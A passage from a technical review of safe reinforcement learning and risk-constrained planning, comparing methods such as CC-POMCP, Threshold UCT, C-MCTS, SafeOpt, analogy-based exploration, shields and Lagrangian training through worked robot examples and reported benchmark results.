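After each real move, the planner must calculate how much of its limit is left. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with a permitted risk of 0.6. The agent takes an action that has a 50% chance of destroying it, and it survives. If r is the risk from that point on, the policy's total risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r. To keep this total within 0.6, r can be at most 0.2, so the limit drops from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the agent survived.

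Kurečka and colleagues argue that both RAMCP and CC-POMCP get this update wrong. Their counterexample for CC-POMCP has a cost limit of 0.5 and can be pictured as two rooms. The first action has no cost and leads to room A or room B with equal probability. In room B, the agent always incurs a cost of 1. In room A, it can either avoid any cost or accept a cost of 1 in return for a reward of 1.

Room B alone contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected cost, which uses up the whole limit. An agent that reaches room A must therefore play safe. But CC-POMCP's update depends only on the action and its immediate cost, not on which room the agent reached, so the agent enters room A with an allowance of 0.5 and gambles half the time. Its total expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is 50% over the limit.

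The arithmetic is right, and the update in CC-POMCP's published pseudocode has this flaw, but the paper's text describes a better rule. It sets the new allowance to the expected cost stored at the node the agent actually reached. With perfect estimates, this would give the correct values of 0 in room A and 1 in room B, so the mistake seems to be in the pseudocode rather than in the idea of penalizing cost. Perfect estimates would take unlimited simulations, though, so the better rule could also go wrong in practice.

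The complaint about RAMCP is that its allowance can grow when it should not. In a sound update, the cost of the move plus the new allowance, averaged over the possible outcomes, never exceeds the old allowance. A planner could break this rule in the two-room example by assuming, in each room, that the other room would have cost nothing. It would then set its allowance to 0.5/0.5 = 1 in either room, and its expected cost would be 1, double the limit.

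Kurečka and colleagues saw RAMCP's allowance grow out of control in this way in a task where costs were easy to underestimate, and the limit in effect stopped constraining the planner. A search guided only by reward is especially likely to underestimate the cost of branches it seldom visits.

### Threshold UCT: storing the whole trade-off

Threshold UCT stores a Pareto curve at every node, which gives the best reward attainable at each level of cost, so it does not have to guess how much to penalize each unit of cost. For the rotten bridge, the curve is the line from (0, 4) to (0.5, 5), and storing its two end points is enough. After each simulation, the planner updates the curves from the bottom of the tree up. It combines the curves of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, then merges the curves of the different actions and discards any point that a mixture of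 others can beat. With a black-box simulator, it estimates the probabilities by counting simulated outcomes.

To choose an action, the planner finds the stored point just below its allowance Δ, with cost c₁, and the point just above it, with cost c₂. It plays the action with the higher cost with probability

(Δ − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

and otherwise the one with the lower cost. For the rotten bridge, this is (0.05 − 0)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.1. If every point is above the allowance, the planner plays the action with the lowest cost, and if every point is below it, the one with the highest reward.

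The allowance then depends on the result of the lottery. If the robot draws the road, its new allowance is 0. If it draws the bridge, the allowance rises to 0.5. The average is still 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Once the robot has crossed safely, the allowance falls to 0, because the risk of falling has used up the full 0.5. In the two-room example, the same method gives an allowance of 0 in room A and 1 in room B.

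The search also explores differently from UCT. Its bonus lowers the estimated cost of a rarely tried action as well as raising its estimated reward, so the planner looks for safe paths as well as high-reward ones. Each new node also starts with an extra point at zero cost and zero reward, in case the first simulation missed a safe path.

Kurečka and colleagues compared the three planners on about 4,000 combinations of map, limit and other settings, with 300 runs of each. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a grid where a trap may destroy it. In SoftAvoid, traps add to the cost but never end the run. In Manhattan, a vehicle drives through a model of New York traffic, earns a reward for each maintenance job it completes and incurs a cost if it arrives late. The table gives the share of settings in which the average cost stayed within the limit, with the number of simulations per move in parentheses.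 All figures are for the longest search time.

| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 78% (705) | 59% (2,298) | 69% (7,006) |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 81% (1,042) | 91% (2,587) | 52% (1,458) |
| Manhattan | 75% (387) | 94% (349) | 25% (427) |

CC-POMCP looks like the safest planner on the two larger tasks mainly because it did so little. In Manhattan it turned down almost all the maintenance jobs, and in some settings it earned about a tenth as much reward as Threshold UCT. RAMCP tended to earn high rewards in the settings where it stayed within the cost limit. It was about as safe as the others with a limit of zero, but much less safe when the limit allowed some cost, because it detected whether a plan had any cost but not how much.

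Threshold UCT had the best balance, although it exceeded the limit in a quarter of the Manhattan settings. It passed in all of them under a looser test that allowed an extra 0.05 of expected cost. That margin matters little when the limit is 0.6, but it would double the permitted risk for the robot at the bridge. More computation did not reliably help. On the large SoftAvoid maps, the share of settings within the limit fell from 86% to 81% when the planner had five times as long per move, perhaps because a better search uses more of the permitted cost.

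### Learning about danger before the search

A planner on a working robot needs a fast simulator, but fast simulators are often inaccurate. C-MCTS therefore trains its safety critic beforehand on a slow, accurate simulator and uses a fast one for the search. During the search, the planner adds the cost along a simulated path to the critic's prediction of the remaining cost, and it cuts off the branch if the total exceeds the limit.

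The critic would predict a cost of 0.5 for the rotten bridge, so C-MCTS would prune the bridge from the search tree and always take the road, earning 0.1 less reward than the lottery.

The most useful training examples for the critic are states where the choice of action decides whether the agent stays within the limit. Any one policy rarely reaches such states, so C-MCTS varies the policy's caution while collecting training data. It does this by adjusting the weight of a cost penalty, much like the one in CC-POMCP.

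*C-MCTS* reports that its planner needs far fewer simulations than CC-POMCP. On a small Rocksample map, it earned 13.93 with about a thousand simulations per move, while CC-POMCP needed about a million to earn 13.72. On an 11-by-11 map, it earned 7.14 with a thousand simulations, and CC-POMCP earned 5.26 with a million. It also broke the limit in fewer episodes than the other planners, although its average cost was the closest to the limit. The comparison leaves out the simulations used to train the critic, which is reasonable if a robot will use the same critic for a long time, but less so if it will perform the task only once.

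The critic is a group of neural networks. When their predictions differ too much, the planner ignores them and keeps the action in the tree, so C-MCTS permits actions whose danger it cannot reliably estimate. In one experiment, a strict standard of agreement made the planner discard most of the predictions, and its average cost rose above the limit. With a looser standard, the average cost stayed below the limit. For a system that can do serious damage, it seems wiser to cut off every unfamiliar action by default, even though this would reduce the reward somewhat.

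A separate critic helps most when the fast simulator leaves out something important. In one test, the grid had gusts of wind but the planning simulator had none. CC-POMCP relied on this simulator, took the windy route and entered forbidden squares. C-MCTS, whose critic had trained with roughly the right amount of wind, took another route and had no violations in 100 episodes.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) also uses neural networks to estimate danger, but as the probability of failure instead of the expected total cost. The planner limits this probability with a threshold that it adapts as it plans. It chooses actions based on both their estimated values and how often the search visited them.

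According to Kurečka and colleagues, ConstrainedZero produces only non-random policies and does not track the risks that the agent has already taken and survived, so it solves a different problem from theirs. The difference can be large over a long task. A planner that renews a 5% risk allowance before every move could take a 5% risk ten times, for a total risk of about 40%.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

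A limit on expected cost can allow rare disasters. Suppose one route costs 1 on every trip, and another costs 100 on one trip in a hundred and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the limit allows either both routes or neither.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) instead limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. The CVaR is 1 for the first route and 10 for the second, so a limit of 5 would rule out only the second.

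CVaR adds less when there is only one kind of harm. The sound bridge has a 2% risk of a fall. Out of every hundred trips, the worst ten include the two falls, so the CVaR is 0.2. For any risk up to 10%, the CVaR at this level is ten times the risk. A CVaR limit of 0.05 would therefore be the same as a risk limit of 0.5%, and the robot could not use even the sound bridge.

The first planner, CVaR-MCTS, works much like CC-POMCP but penalizes the estimated CVaR. It also adds a margin to the estimate for actions it has rarely tried, so it treats them as riskier than the estimate alone would imply. The second, W-MCTS, adds another margin to allow for errors in the model. This margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N visits to a state.

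In a grid with hazardous squares, both planners brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, and ordinary tree search did not. Zhang and colleagues then tested them in four driving simulations, with 30 runs of each. On the highway, W-MCTS had the highest average reward (0.84) and the lowest CVaR (0.24), followed by CVaR-MCTS (0.76 and 0.30), C-MCTS (0.54 and 0.56) and ordinary tree search (0.41 and 0.70). They did not include Threshold UCT in the comparison.

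W-MCTS clearly ranked first, but it is harder to say whether it stayed within the cost limit of 0.2 per step, or 4 in total over 20 steps. The reported figures seem more likely to be averages per step than totals, because the rewards are also below 1. If so, even W-MCTS exceeded the limit in all four simulations. If the figures are totals, every planner was far below the limit, including the one that planned without it.

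### What the guarantees assume

Brázdil and colleagues state that RAlph gives up formal guarantees in exchange for speed, since nothing ensures that the learned predictor is accurate. Most of the other planners have theorems, but these guarantee quite different things.

For CC-POMCP, Lee and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, the Lagrange multiplier on cost is either already nearly right or moves in the right direction at its next update. They assume that the error in UCT's cost estimates shrinks at the usual rate and that the planner starts a new tree after each change to the multiplier. The theorem does not cover the total cost over a series of real moves, which is where the planner fails in the two-room example.

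Threshold UCT's guarantee covers the total cost. In problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, if some policy meets the limit Δ, then for any ε there is a number of simulations per move that keeps the planner's expected cost at or below Δ + ε. The theorem does not give that number or the reward the planner will earn. Its proof depends on visiting every possible history many times, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. A few hundred simulations per move in a 200-step Manhattan run are far too few for this, so the good results there are experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

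The argument for C-MCTS is only a sketch. If the critic overestimates the cost of an action, the planner avoids that action, which is safe but may reduce reward. If it underestimates the cost, the planner tries the action in the accurate simulator, breaks the limit there and adds the run to the training data. *C-MCTS* concludes that the underestimates will eventually disappear. This assumes that the simulated runs reach every dangerous underestimate and that correcting one prediction doesn't make another worse, which is hard to ensure with neural networks.

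Zhang and colleagues give explicit numbers. Suppose that the estimated CVaR is within the limit and that each step costs between 0 and 1. The true CVaR then exceeds the limit by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the planner has visited each internal node at least

4 · ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)² · ε²)

times. K is the number of cost limits, and α is 0.9 when the measure covers the worst tenth of outcomes. With one limit and both ε and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 590,000 visits to every node. Rare outcomes are expensive to measure, because nine samples out of ten say little about the worst tenth. The theorem is also conditional, as it vouches for a plan whose estimate meets the limit but does not promise that the search will find one.

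Stronger proofs are possible for planners that have no cost limit. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, minimise a single measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(β · total cost)]

A higher β makes the agent more cautious. The agent never needs a random policy to optimize this objective, and the planner's estimate provably converges to the best achievable value, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n after n simulations. In a simulated grocery-packing task, the planner crushed or spilled items 40 times in 500 episodes with β = 1 and 7 times with β = 25.

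The drawback is that the designer has to choose β, which doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk. If rewards count as negative costs, a robot at the rotten bridge crosses when β is 0.08 and takes the road when β is 0.09. A designer who wants a risk of at most 5% would have to find the right value by trial and error, as with a fixed penalty for falling.

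## The case for exploring the real system within known safe limits

Many systems have no simulator good enough to plan with. For example, clinicians who stimulate an injured spinal cord can only find out how well a pattern of pulses works by trying it, and a bad pattern can be painful. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) suggests starting with treatments similar to those already known to be safe, then using each result to determine which further treatments are safe enough to try. An agent can learn on the real system in the same way if it starts with safe actions and tries new ones only when its evidence indicates that they are safe enough.

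People often learn dangerous skills by staying within limits they know are safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice pilot with a radio-controlled helicopter, who spins up the blades until it barely lifts off, then quickly puts it down. Until the pilot has more skill, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if the pilot shuts it down.

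The pilot already knows that a fall from a few centimetres does no damage. An agent needs similar knowledge before its first real action. Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless without any assumptions, because the agent would not know where to start. The case for this kind of exploration therefore depends on what each method has to know in advance and what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

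### Going only where there is a way back

Exploration methods usually assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel write that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" when this assumption holds. It fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash, so they let the agent explore only states from which it will probably be able to return.

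The agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the system might work. It leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy, and at some random time T someone calls it back. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall at time T) ≥ δ

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the system. Here δ is the probability of success, so a higher value is safer.

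The robot at the fork faces a risk of 0.26 on its first crossing. Even if the road home from the far side is perfectly safe, its probability of getting back is only 0.74. A safety level of 0.95 rules out the crossing, and a level of 0.7 allows it.

Simpler definitions of safety don't work. Labeling each state as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can pass through the same state. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, the unsafe policy repeats a gamble in that state until it loses. Requiring that a way back exist in every version of the system the agent considers possible isn't enough either. If the way back is on the left in one version and on the right in another, an agent that can't tell which version it is in may choose wrongly.

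Averaging over the possible versions causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a door behind the robot has an 80% chance of being permanently unlocked and a 20% chance of being permanently locked. In the averaged model, every attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying always gets out eventually. In reality, the robot has a 20% chance of being trapped for good.

The correct definition is hard to compute with. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for every case is very unlikely. Their practical method goes back to the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

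σ(s,a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′, which the agent does not know. E averages over the agent's belief, and p(s′) is the average of P(s′) under that belief. They prove that the corrected model never overestimates the chance of getting back.

For the door, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. If v is the estimated chance of getting out, then v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of being trapped at 40%, twice the true 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel saw this in one of their test grids, where the way back had the same 20% chance of being blocked. Their agent took the risk only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

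The algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the exploration policy that gathers the most reward and information within the limit. It takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. Each new plan treats the current position as home, so the safety level applies only to each individual plan, and the risks can add up over a long mission.

The main experiment simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Moldovan and Abbeel scored the rover by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps. With no safety limit, it soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 with δ = 0.98 and 35,975 with δ = 0.70, but with δ = 1 it could not explore safely at all. A rover that used the averaged model without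 the penalty did as badly as the one with no limit, even with δ = 0.98.

The cautious rover learned more than the reckless one because a rover stops learning once it is trapped. Caution added modestly to computing time, with each step taking about 6 seconds to plan at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds without a limit.

The rover started with a satellite height map, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and the exact limit on the slopes it could climb. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of this prior knowledge. If loose sand lowered the real climbing limit to 3 degrees, a 4-degree slope on the rover's planned return route would strand it, even though the calculated risk stayed low.

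### Growing the safe set

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options, such as electrode settings, and measures how well each choice works. An option x is safe if its true value f(x) is at least a threshold h. The agent has to know at least one safe option and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the value can change from one option to a similar one.

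After each measurement, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every option together with a margin of error. Let ℓ(x) be the lower end of the range for option x. SafeOpt adds a new option x′ to the safe set if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x already in the set, where d is the distance between the two options.

Suppose a robot is testing how close to a cliff the ground will support it. The firmness of the ground under it is at least 0.5 above the safety threshold, and the robot knows that firmness can fall by at most 2 per metre. All the ground within 0.5/2 = 0.25 metres must then be safe.

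If the firmness really falls by 1 per metre towards the cliff, the robot finds a margin of 0.25 after moving 0.25 metres. It can then safely move another 0.125 metres, then 0.0625, and so on. With perfect measurements, it can get arbitrarily close to the true limit, 0.5 metres from where it started. If it can measure firmness only to within 0.1, it has to stop at 0.4 metres, where the margin is 0.1.

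Sui and colleagues use the same reasoning to define the reachable safe set, which contains everything an agent could certify as safe by repeating this step forever. No algorithm with the same knowledge and accuracy can show that anything outside this set is safe. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best option in this set, which may be worse than the best option overall.

SafeOpt tests a safe option only if it might be the best one or might extend the safe set. Among these options, it picks the one with the widest margin of error. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually comes within ε of the best reachable option. The number of tests required grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with 1/ε².

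Testing the edge of the safe set matters even when the options there look poor. In simulations with 100 random functions, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tested the most promising safe option. Like SafeOpt, the simpler rule was very unlikely to test anything unsafe, but it sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-value options at the edge and so never reached the better ones beyond them.

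They also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test, the algorithms recommended films to a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, and a film was unsafe if the user rated it below the average. An ordinary algorithm made an unsafe recommendation on its fourth try, while SafeOpt's first four were safe. Another test used muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, recorded for 126 electrode settings. The ordinary algorithm soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt very rarely did. However, the model's parameters came from the same kind of data, which a clinician might not have before treating the first patient.

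Later work adapted the method to robots. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant and relies only on the model's margin of error. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once. The algorithm in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still starts from a known safe option and uses a Lipschitz constant to find others.

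SafeOpt assumes that testing one option does not affect which options are available next. In an MDP, however, an action also moves the agent, so a robot needs a safe route to each new place and usually a route back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the approach to MDPs in 2016 by combining it with returnability. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues published a related method in which stability plays a similar role. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) explains that both methods model the unknown part of the system with Gaussian processes and choose actions based on the worst case. It also points out two limitations. The methods assume that the same action always has the same result, and they aim to explore as much as possible instead of earning reward.

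### When the assumed limits are wrong

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant can cause accidents. Suppose the robot near the cliff assumes that firmness falls by at most 2 per metre, but the firmness actually falls by 4. The robot certifies the next 0.25 metres as safe, although the ground becomes unsafe after 0.125.

Assuming too high a limit can stop the robot from exploring at all. If it assumes a limit of 10 per metre, a margin of 0.5 lets it certify only points within 0.05 metres. SafeOpt chooses from a fixed list of points, so if the nearest ones are 0.1 metres away, the robot can't certify any of them and never moves.

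The margin of error matters just as much. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of replaced the margins required by the theory with rules of thumb, such as two standard deviations. With the two-standard-deviation rule, SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe option in 2,862 of their 10,000 runs on a test function. No runs were unsafe when they used a valid formula for the margin and gave it the correct information about the function.

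The valid formula requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a technical measure of its complexity. When Fiedler and colleagues entered 2.5 instead of the true value of 10, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the formula was supposed to keep failures below 1%. They know of no way to derive this bound from realistic knowledge about a practical problem. Setting it very high makes the margins so wide that the algorithm may stop exploring.

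Their own algorithm, LoSBO, avoids the norm. It certifies a new option x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where y is the latest measurement, taken at x, and E is the largest possible measurement error. If the robot near the cliff measures a margin of 0.5 and its instrument can be wrong by up to 0.1, it certifies the next 0.2 metres. This rule is always safe, not just with high probability, as long as L and E are correct. The Gaussian process now only helps the algorithm decide which safe option to test, so a bad model can slow down learning but can't cause an accident.

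An engineer is more likely to know L, the limit on how fast a quantity can change, than the quantity's norm. But the agent can't safely learn L by experimenting, because it needs L to know which experiments are safe. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the algorithm will eventually find the best reachable option, although LoSBO explored well in Fiedler and colleagues' tests.

### Practising on something similar

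Roderick and colleagues introduce Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), which learns about dangerous actions by trying similar ones in safe places. Their example is a tightrope walker, who can practise on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two skyscrapers.

The designer tells the agent which situations resemble each other and how closely. For two actions in two states, the designer provides a table that matches each outcome of one action with an outcome of the other, and an upper limit Δ on the total difference between the probabilities of matched outcomes. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0, and everything the agent learns on the low rope also applies to the high one.

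The robot at the fork could practice on a second bridge of the same age and wood over a shallow ditch. After 40 crossings, it could tell whether the wood was sound or rotten, just as it could with a simulator. Like a simulator, though, the practice bridge may differ from the real one. It might stay dry and sound while the bridge over the ravine rots in the spray.

ASE is stricter than the rule at the fork. It is designed so that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. Roderick and colleagues stress that making each step safe with high probability would not be enough, because small risks add up over a long run. ASE therefore certifies an action only if it can rule out every dangerous outcome, so the agent would never cross even the sound bridge, where the risk of a fall is 2%.

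To rule out an outcome, the agent has to know the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. If that minimum is 0.02, a possible outcome has at most about a 0.2% chance of not appearing in 300 trials. Without a known minimum, no number of trials could rule out a very rare disaster.

The algorithm first finds the route that would be best if everything uncertain turned out well. If the whole route has been certified as safe, the agent follows it. If not, the agent first tries safe actions that resemble the uncertain ones on the route. This way, it doesn't spend time proving the safety of places it has no reason to visit.

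In tests on a simulated grid world and a platform game, ASE and the other safe algorithms never reached a dangerous state. Three ordinary algorithms, which used the same analogies to learn but not to avoid danger, reached on average 85, 5,016 and 915 dangerous states in the grid world and 83, 542 and 768 in the game. ASE also took far fewer poor actions than the other safe algorithms before it settled on a good policy.

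Under demanding assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and makes only a limited number of poor choices compared with the best safe policy. The agent needs a safe starting area in which it can move freely, and it must know in advance which actions are immediately dangerous. Whenever it reaches the edge of its safe area, that area must contain close matches for every action it might need on the way back. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.02, "close" means that the outcome probabilities differ by at most 0.005 in total.

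The analogies also have to be right. In the platform game, a jump works the same way anywhere on one type of surface but may work differently on ice and on concrete, and the agent's analogies reflected this. If a designer had treated the two surfaces as the same, the agent could have used experience from concrete to certify a jump from ice as safe, and slid off the edge.

### Shields

A shield is a separate component that checks the agent's actions, so the learning algorithm does not have to avoid unsafe actions on its own. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, credit Alshiekh and colleagues with introducing shields to reinforcement learning. The original shield needs a model of the system and a precise statement of what must never happen. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces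 any unsafe action the agent chooses.

A program builds the shield by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. A state is safe if the agent has a strategy that avoids every violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in safe states.

One test problem is a 100-litre water tank that must never become empty or full. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres per step, and 0 or 1 litres flow out. The controller must also wait at least three steps between valve changes to protect the hardware. If the valve has to stay open for three steps, the water can rise by up to 6 litres, so the shield must forbid opening it at 94 litres or more. A one-step check would allow opening the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the controller could close it.

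The agent can learn by any method, even at random, without breaking the rule, as long as the model is correct. If it is wrong, the shield can allow an unsafe action. For example, if the real inflow could reach 3 litres per step, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

This approach also needs only a list of all possible outcomes, not their exact probabilities. But because it plans for the worst case, it treats unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. At the fork, such a shield would forbid crossing the bridge even if it was sound.

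### Shields without a given model

Engineers often don't have a model of the system they want to protect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) use recorded data instead. Before learning starts, a robot records 500 time steps while carrying out random commands in an empty space. A safety layer then uses these data to calculate a region that contains every position the robot could reach under a given plan, if the method's assumptions hold.

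At each step, the learning agent proposes a plan. If the plan could take the robot into an obstacle, the safety layer adjusts it to avoid the obstacle. Every approved plan must end with the robot stopped. If the layer can't find a new safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous one and brakes. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, even when the learning agent starts with a random policy.

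Selim and colleagues tested this layer in four simulated tasks against an agent with no safety layer and three other safety methods (SAILR, SECAS and RTS). The table gives the collision rates.

| Task | No safety layer | SAILR | SECAS | RTS | Reachability layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 48% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | 59% | 9.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Point robot | 11.4% | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
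| Hexarotor in wind | 63% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 0% |

The reachability layer also produced the highest average reward in all four tasks. The quadrotor reached its goal in 76% of episodes with the layer and 54% without it. Avoiding crashes seems to have helped, since a crash ended the episode.

The guarantee requires a robot that can brake to a stop, obstacles that don't move, accurate sensors and a limit on random disturbances. It also requires a Lipschitz constant, which Selim and colleagues estimate from the recorded data. The robot can collect this data safely by following random commands in an empty space, where it has nothing to hit. That would not work for a patient or a power grid, which has no equivalent of an empty space.

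Selim and colleagues state that the guarantee also holds only if the recorded data represent how the robot behaves in use. The hexarotor collected its data in wind. If the wind later became stronger than any in the data, the robot could drift out of the calculated region and into an obstacle. They found 500 time steps of data to be enough in their tests but did not prove how much a robot needs.

In dynamic shielding, the method of Waga and colleagues, the agent starts with no model and no recorded data, only a description of what counts as a violation. It builds a model from its own experience as it learns, and it treats situations as equivalent if similar sequences of actions have had the same results. After a collision with one wall, the shield can therefore block similar moves towards other walls.

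The shield starts with almost no information. If it blocked every unfamiliar action, the agent could never learn, so it allows each action until there is evidence that the action is unsafe. Some accidents are therefore unavoidable. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield becomes safe in the limit if the agent explores enough and the system responds the same way whenever the agent and the environment repeat their moves. They do not prove that learning is safe before then.

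In seven simulated tests, dynamic shielding produced fewer training episodes with violations than ordinary learning or an earlier method that also needs no model. In a car-racing game, it reduced these episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a grid where a robot had to avoid walls and another robot, it reduced them only from about 6,996 to 5,623. That reduction might be useful if recovering from each collision takes a few minutes, but 5,623 such episodes would be far too many for a robot that a fall would destroy.

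The final policies were usually at least as safe as those trained without the shield. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid task, it fell from 80% to 73%, probably because the shield had also blocked some useful experience. Dynamic shielding needs almost no prior knowledge, unlike the water-tank shield, but as a result the agent commits real violations during training.

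### Can the agent get stuck?

An agent that leaves its safe region only with proof that doing so is safe may never find the best policy. If an unsafe region separates two safe ones, SafeOpt can't certify a path across it, even if the options on the other side are much better. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, an ordinary algorithm that ignored safety found better options than the best one SafeOpt could safely reach.

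Some of this loss is avoidable because it comes from poor search. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), SafeOpt expands its safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. The paper's method, like ASE, expands only towards where the best option might be. This saves tests and can find a good policy sooner, but it does not enlarge the reachable set.

The rest of the loss comes from a lack of knowledge. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) accepts this loss and, like Sui and colleagues, treats the best safely reachable option as the proper goal. It would be unfair to criticise an agent for missing an option it could not have known was safe. However, a company that wants the best policy may reasonably care more about the size of the loss than about whether the agent could have avoided it.

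Roderick and colleagues guarantee that their agent will not stay stuck, but only because they assume it can always find analogies close enough to keep expanding its known safe limits. They acknowledge that without this assumption, the agent might act poorly forever.

Exploring within safety limits can work better than exploring without them. In the Mars rover example, the rover with no safety limit got stuck, and the cautious rovers explored more. When mistakes are irreversible, an agent that takes every chance to learn may soon be unable to keep exploring. Caution is a greater disadvantage when the agent can recover from its mistakes or when its safe region is very small.

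The robot at the fork has a very small safe region, since the road is the only route it knows to be safe. A Lipschitz constant doesn't help it, because the risk of falling does not change gradually from the road to the bridge. A similar bridge over a ditch would help.

How much it matters to stay within safe limits depends on how much harm a violation would do. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a crash sometimes means only a failed test run, with no damage to the robot. They consider SafeOpt a poor choice in such cases, because accepting a few crashes may allow the agent to explore more aggressively and find a better policy.

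## The case for tolerating some violations during learning

Fiedler and colleagues' point about failed test runs applies to many kinds of harm. If a warehouse robot scrapes a shelf, someone can repaint it, and the owner may accept a few hundred scrapes in return for a faster robot. On this view, an agent learning on the real system may exceed its cost limit early in learning, as long as the total damage stays bounded and the final policy meets the limit.

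An agent that is allowed some violations during learning needs no known safe region, Lipschitz constant or model, because it learns which actions are dangerous by trying them. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms with no memory of past trials must keep having unsafe experiences, because they can't learn from earlier ones.

### Raising the penalty until the agent complies

The most common method is Lagrangian training. It adjusts a penalty on cost, as the planner CC-POMCP does, but between rounds of experience instead of during a search. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

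J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the cost limit. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates the multiplier λ, which is the penalty per unit of excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d))

The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive fast, with 20 deliveries and 8 scrapes per shift, or slowly, with 16 deliveries and 2 scrapes. The limit is 3 scrapes, λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1. Fast driving then scores 20 − 5λ and slow driving scores 16 + λ.

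| Shift | λ | Fast | Slow | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 | fast | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 | fast | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15 | 17 | slow | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 17 | 16.6 | fast | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 14.5 | 17.1 | slow | −0.1 |

The robot breaks the limit on its first two shifts because only scrapes can raise the penalty. It then drives slowly for four shifts. Slow driving stays below the limit, so the penalty shrinks until fast driving becomes worthwhile again on shift 7. From then on, the robot drives fast every sixth shift.

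In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a high starting penalty of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot. The robot stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They also argue that a high starting penalty would not be enough to prevent violations in general, because the penalty may have dropped by the time the agent discovers a new and dangerous skill. In their tests, a simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then its constraint cost rose sharply.

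### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian training gives no guarantees about the policies it produces before it finishes. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep each of these policies close to the constraint limit. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one, and it changes the policy only slightly each time.

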